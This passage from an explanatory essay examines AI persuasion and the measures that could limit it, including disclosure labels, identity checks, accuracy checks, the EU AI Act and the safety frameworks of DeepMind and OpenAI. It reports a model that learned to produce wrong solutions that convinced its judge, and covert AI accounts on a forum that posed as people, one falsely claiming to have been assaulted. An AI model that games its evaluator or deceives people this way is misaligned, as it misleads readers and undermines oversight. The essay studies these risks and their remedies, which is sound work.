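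A deeper objection is that a group can endorse a statement without having deliberated well. The group can agree on something false, and the machine didn't check facts. A vague statement may win approval because each side reads it differently. People also deliberate to hear one another's reasons and learn how a policy would harm someone else, and they may miss this if they send their opinions to a machine and get back a paragraph. A system trained on approval could learn to produce agreeable wording, much as Kenton and colleagues' model learned to produce wrong solutions that convinced its judge.

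One argument for using the machine is that many groups never get a good discussion, because loud members dominate, quiet ones give up, and skilled mediators are expensive. If the machine's statement describes the minority's view fairly, some members may be reading a fair account of it for the first time. The results show that the machine drafts statements well. To show that it improves deliberation, researchers would have to test whether members afterwards know more of the relevant facts, can explain the other side's reasons, and still support the statement after hearing new objections.

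### What could limit the risk?

The most common proposal is to require people to disclose when a message was written by AI. An AI label barely weakened evidence-based messages in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, but it would have had more effect on r/ChangeMyView, where readers would have dismissed an AI's claim to have been assaulted and moderators would have removed the comment. However, a disclosure rule works only if people follow it. The Zurich researchers broke it because they wanted valid results, and people running a covert campaign have stronger reasons to do so. Jaidka and Ahmed therefore want both disclosure and independent audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible.

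**Identity checks** would probably reduce the number of fake accounts by making it harder to run thousands of them, but these experiments don't show how much persuasion that would prevent. Reddit makes an account prove that a person runs it only when the site already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Checking everyone would catch more bots but would deter people who need anonymity, including some with true stories about abuse. It also wouldn't stop a verified person from pasting in AI text, or expose an operation like the Russian research centre, which employed real people.

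Limits on length and speed have the best experimental support in private chats, where they removed AI's lead over coached debaters, but they look much less useful on a forum. The Zurich accounts waited at least ten minutes before replying, and half of the released comments were 226 words or shorter, yet the AI still earned deltas at several times the human rate. A limit strict enough to stop the AI would also stop people from making careful arguments.

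The evidence is stronger for accuracy checks than for labels. Costello and colleagues found that telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and that correcting the false claims afterwards reversed their effect. The first measure depends on the operator's cooperation, and the second on someone reaching the misled person later. Both miss misleading selections of true facts, and a fact-checker cannot look up whether an anonymous account really belongs to a trauma counsellor.

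The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative systems since February 2025, although the ban's requirement of significant harm limits its use against political persuasion. The act also requires developers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

The other law, on political advertising, has applied in full since October 2025. Advertisers must say who paid for a political advertisement and whether they targeted it, and they may not target people using profiles based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. The ban on sensitive profiles protects privacy but probably won't make AI much less persuasive, because personal data has added little to its persuasive effect. The requirement to name the sponsor may reduce that effect more, because people can see which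 side is behind a message.

AI developers disagree about how to treat persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI included persuasion as one of four risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but dropped it in April 2025 and now deals with it mainly through rules for users and investigations of misuse.

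DeepMind's approach can stop a dangerous model before release, but the threshold is hard to test. Counting manipulative techniques isn't enough, since they didn't reliably predict success in the company's own experiments, and measuring attitude change in paid conversations can greatly overstate a model's effect in ordinary use, as Velez and colleagues found.

OpenAI's approach responds to what people do, but often only afterwards, and only on OpenAI's own service. When the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the model refused, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had already exposed in 2024. The operators returned with new accounts and made their videos with other companies' tools.
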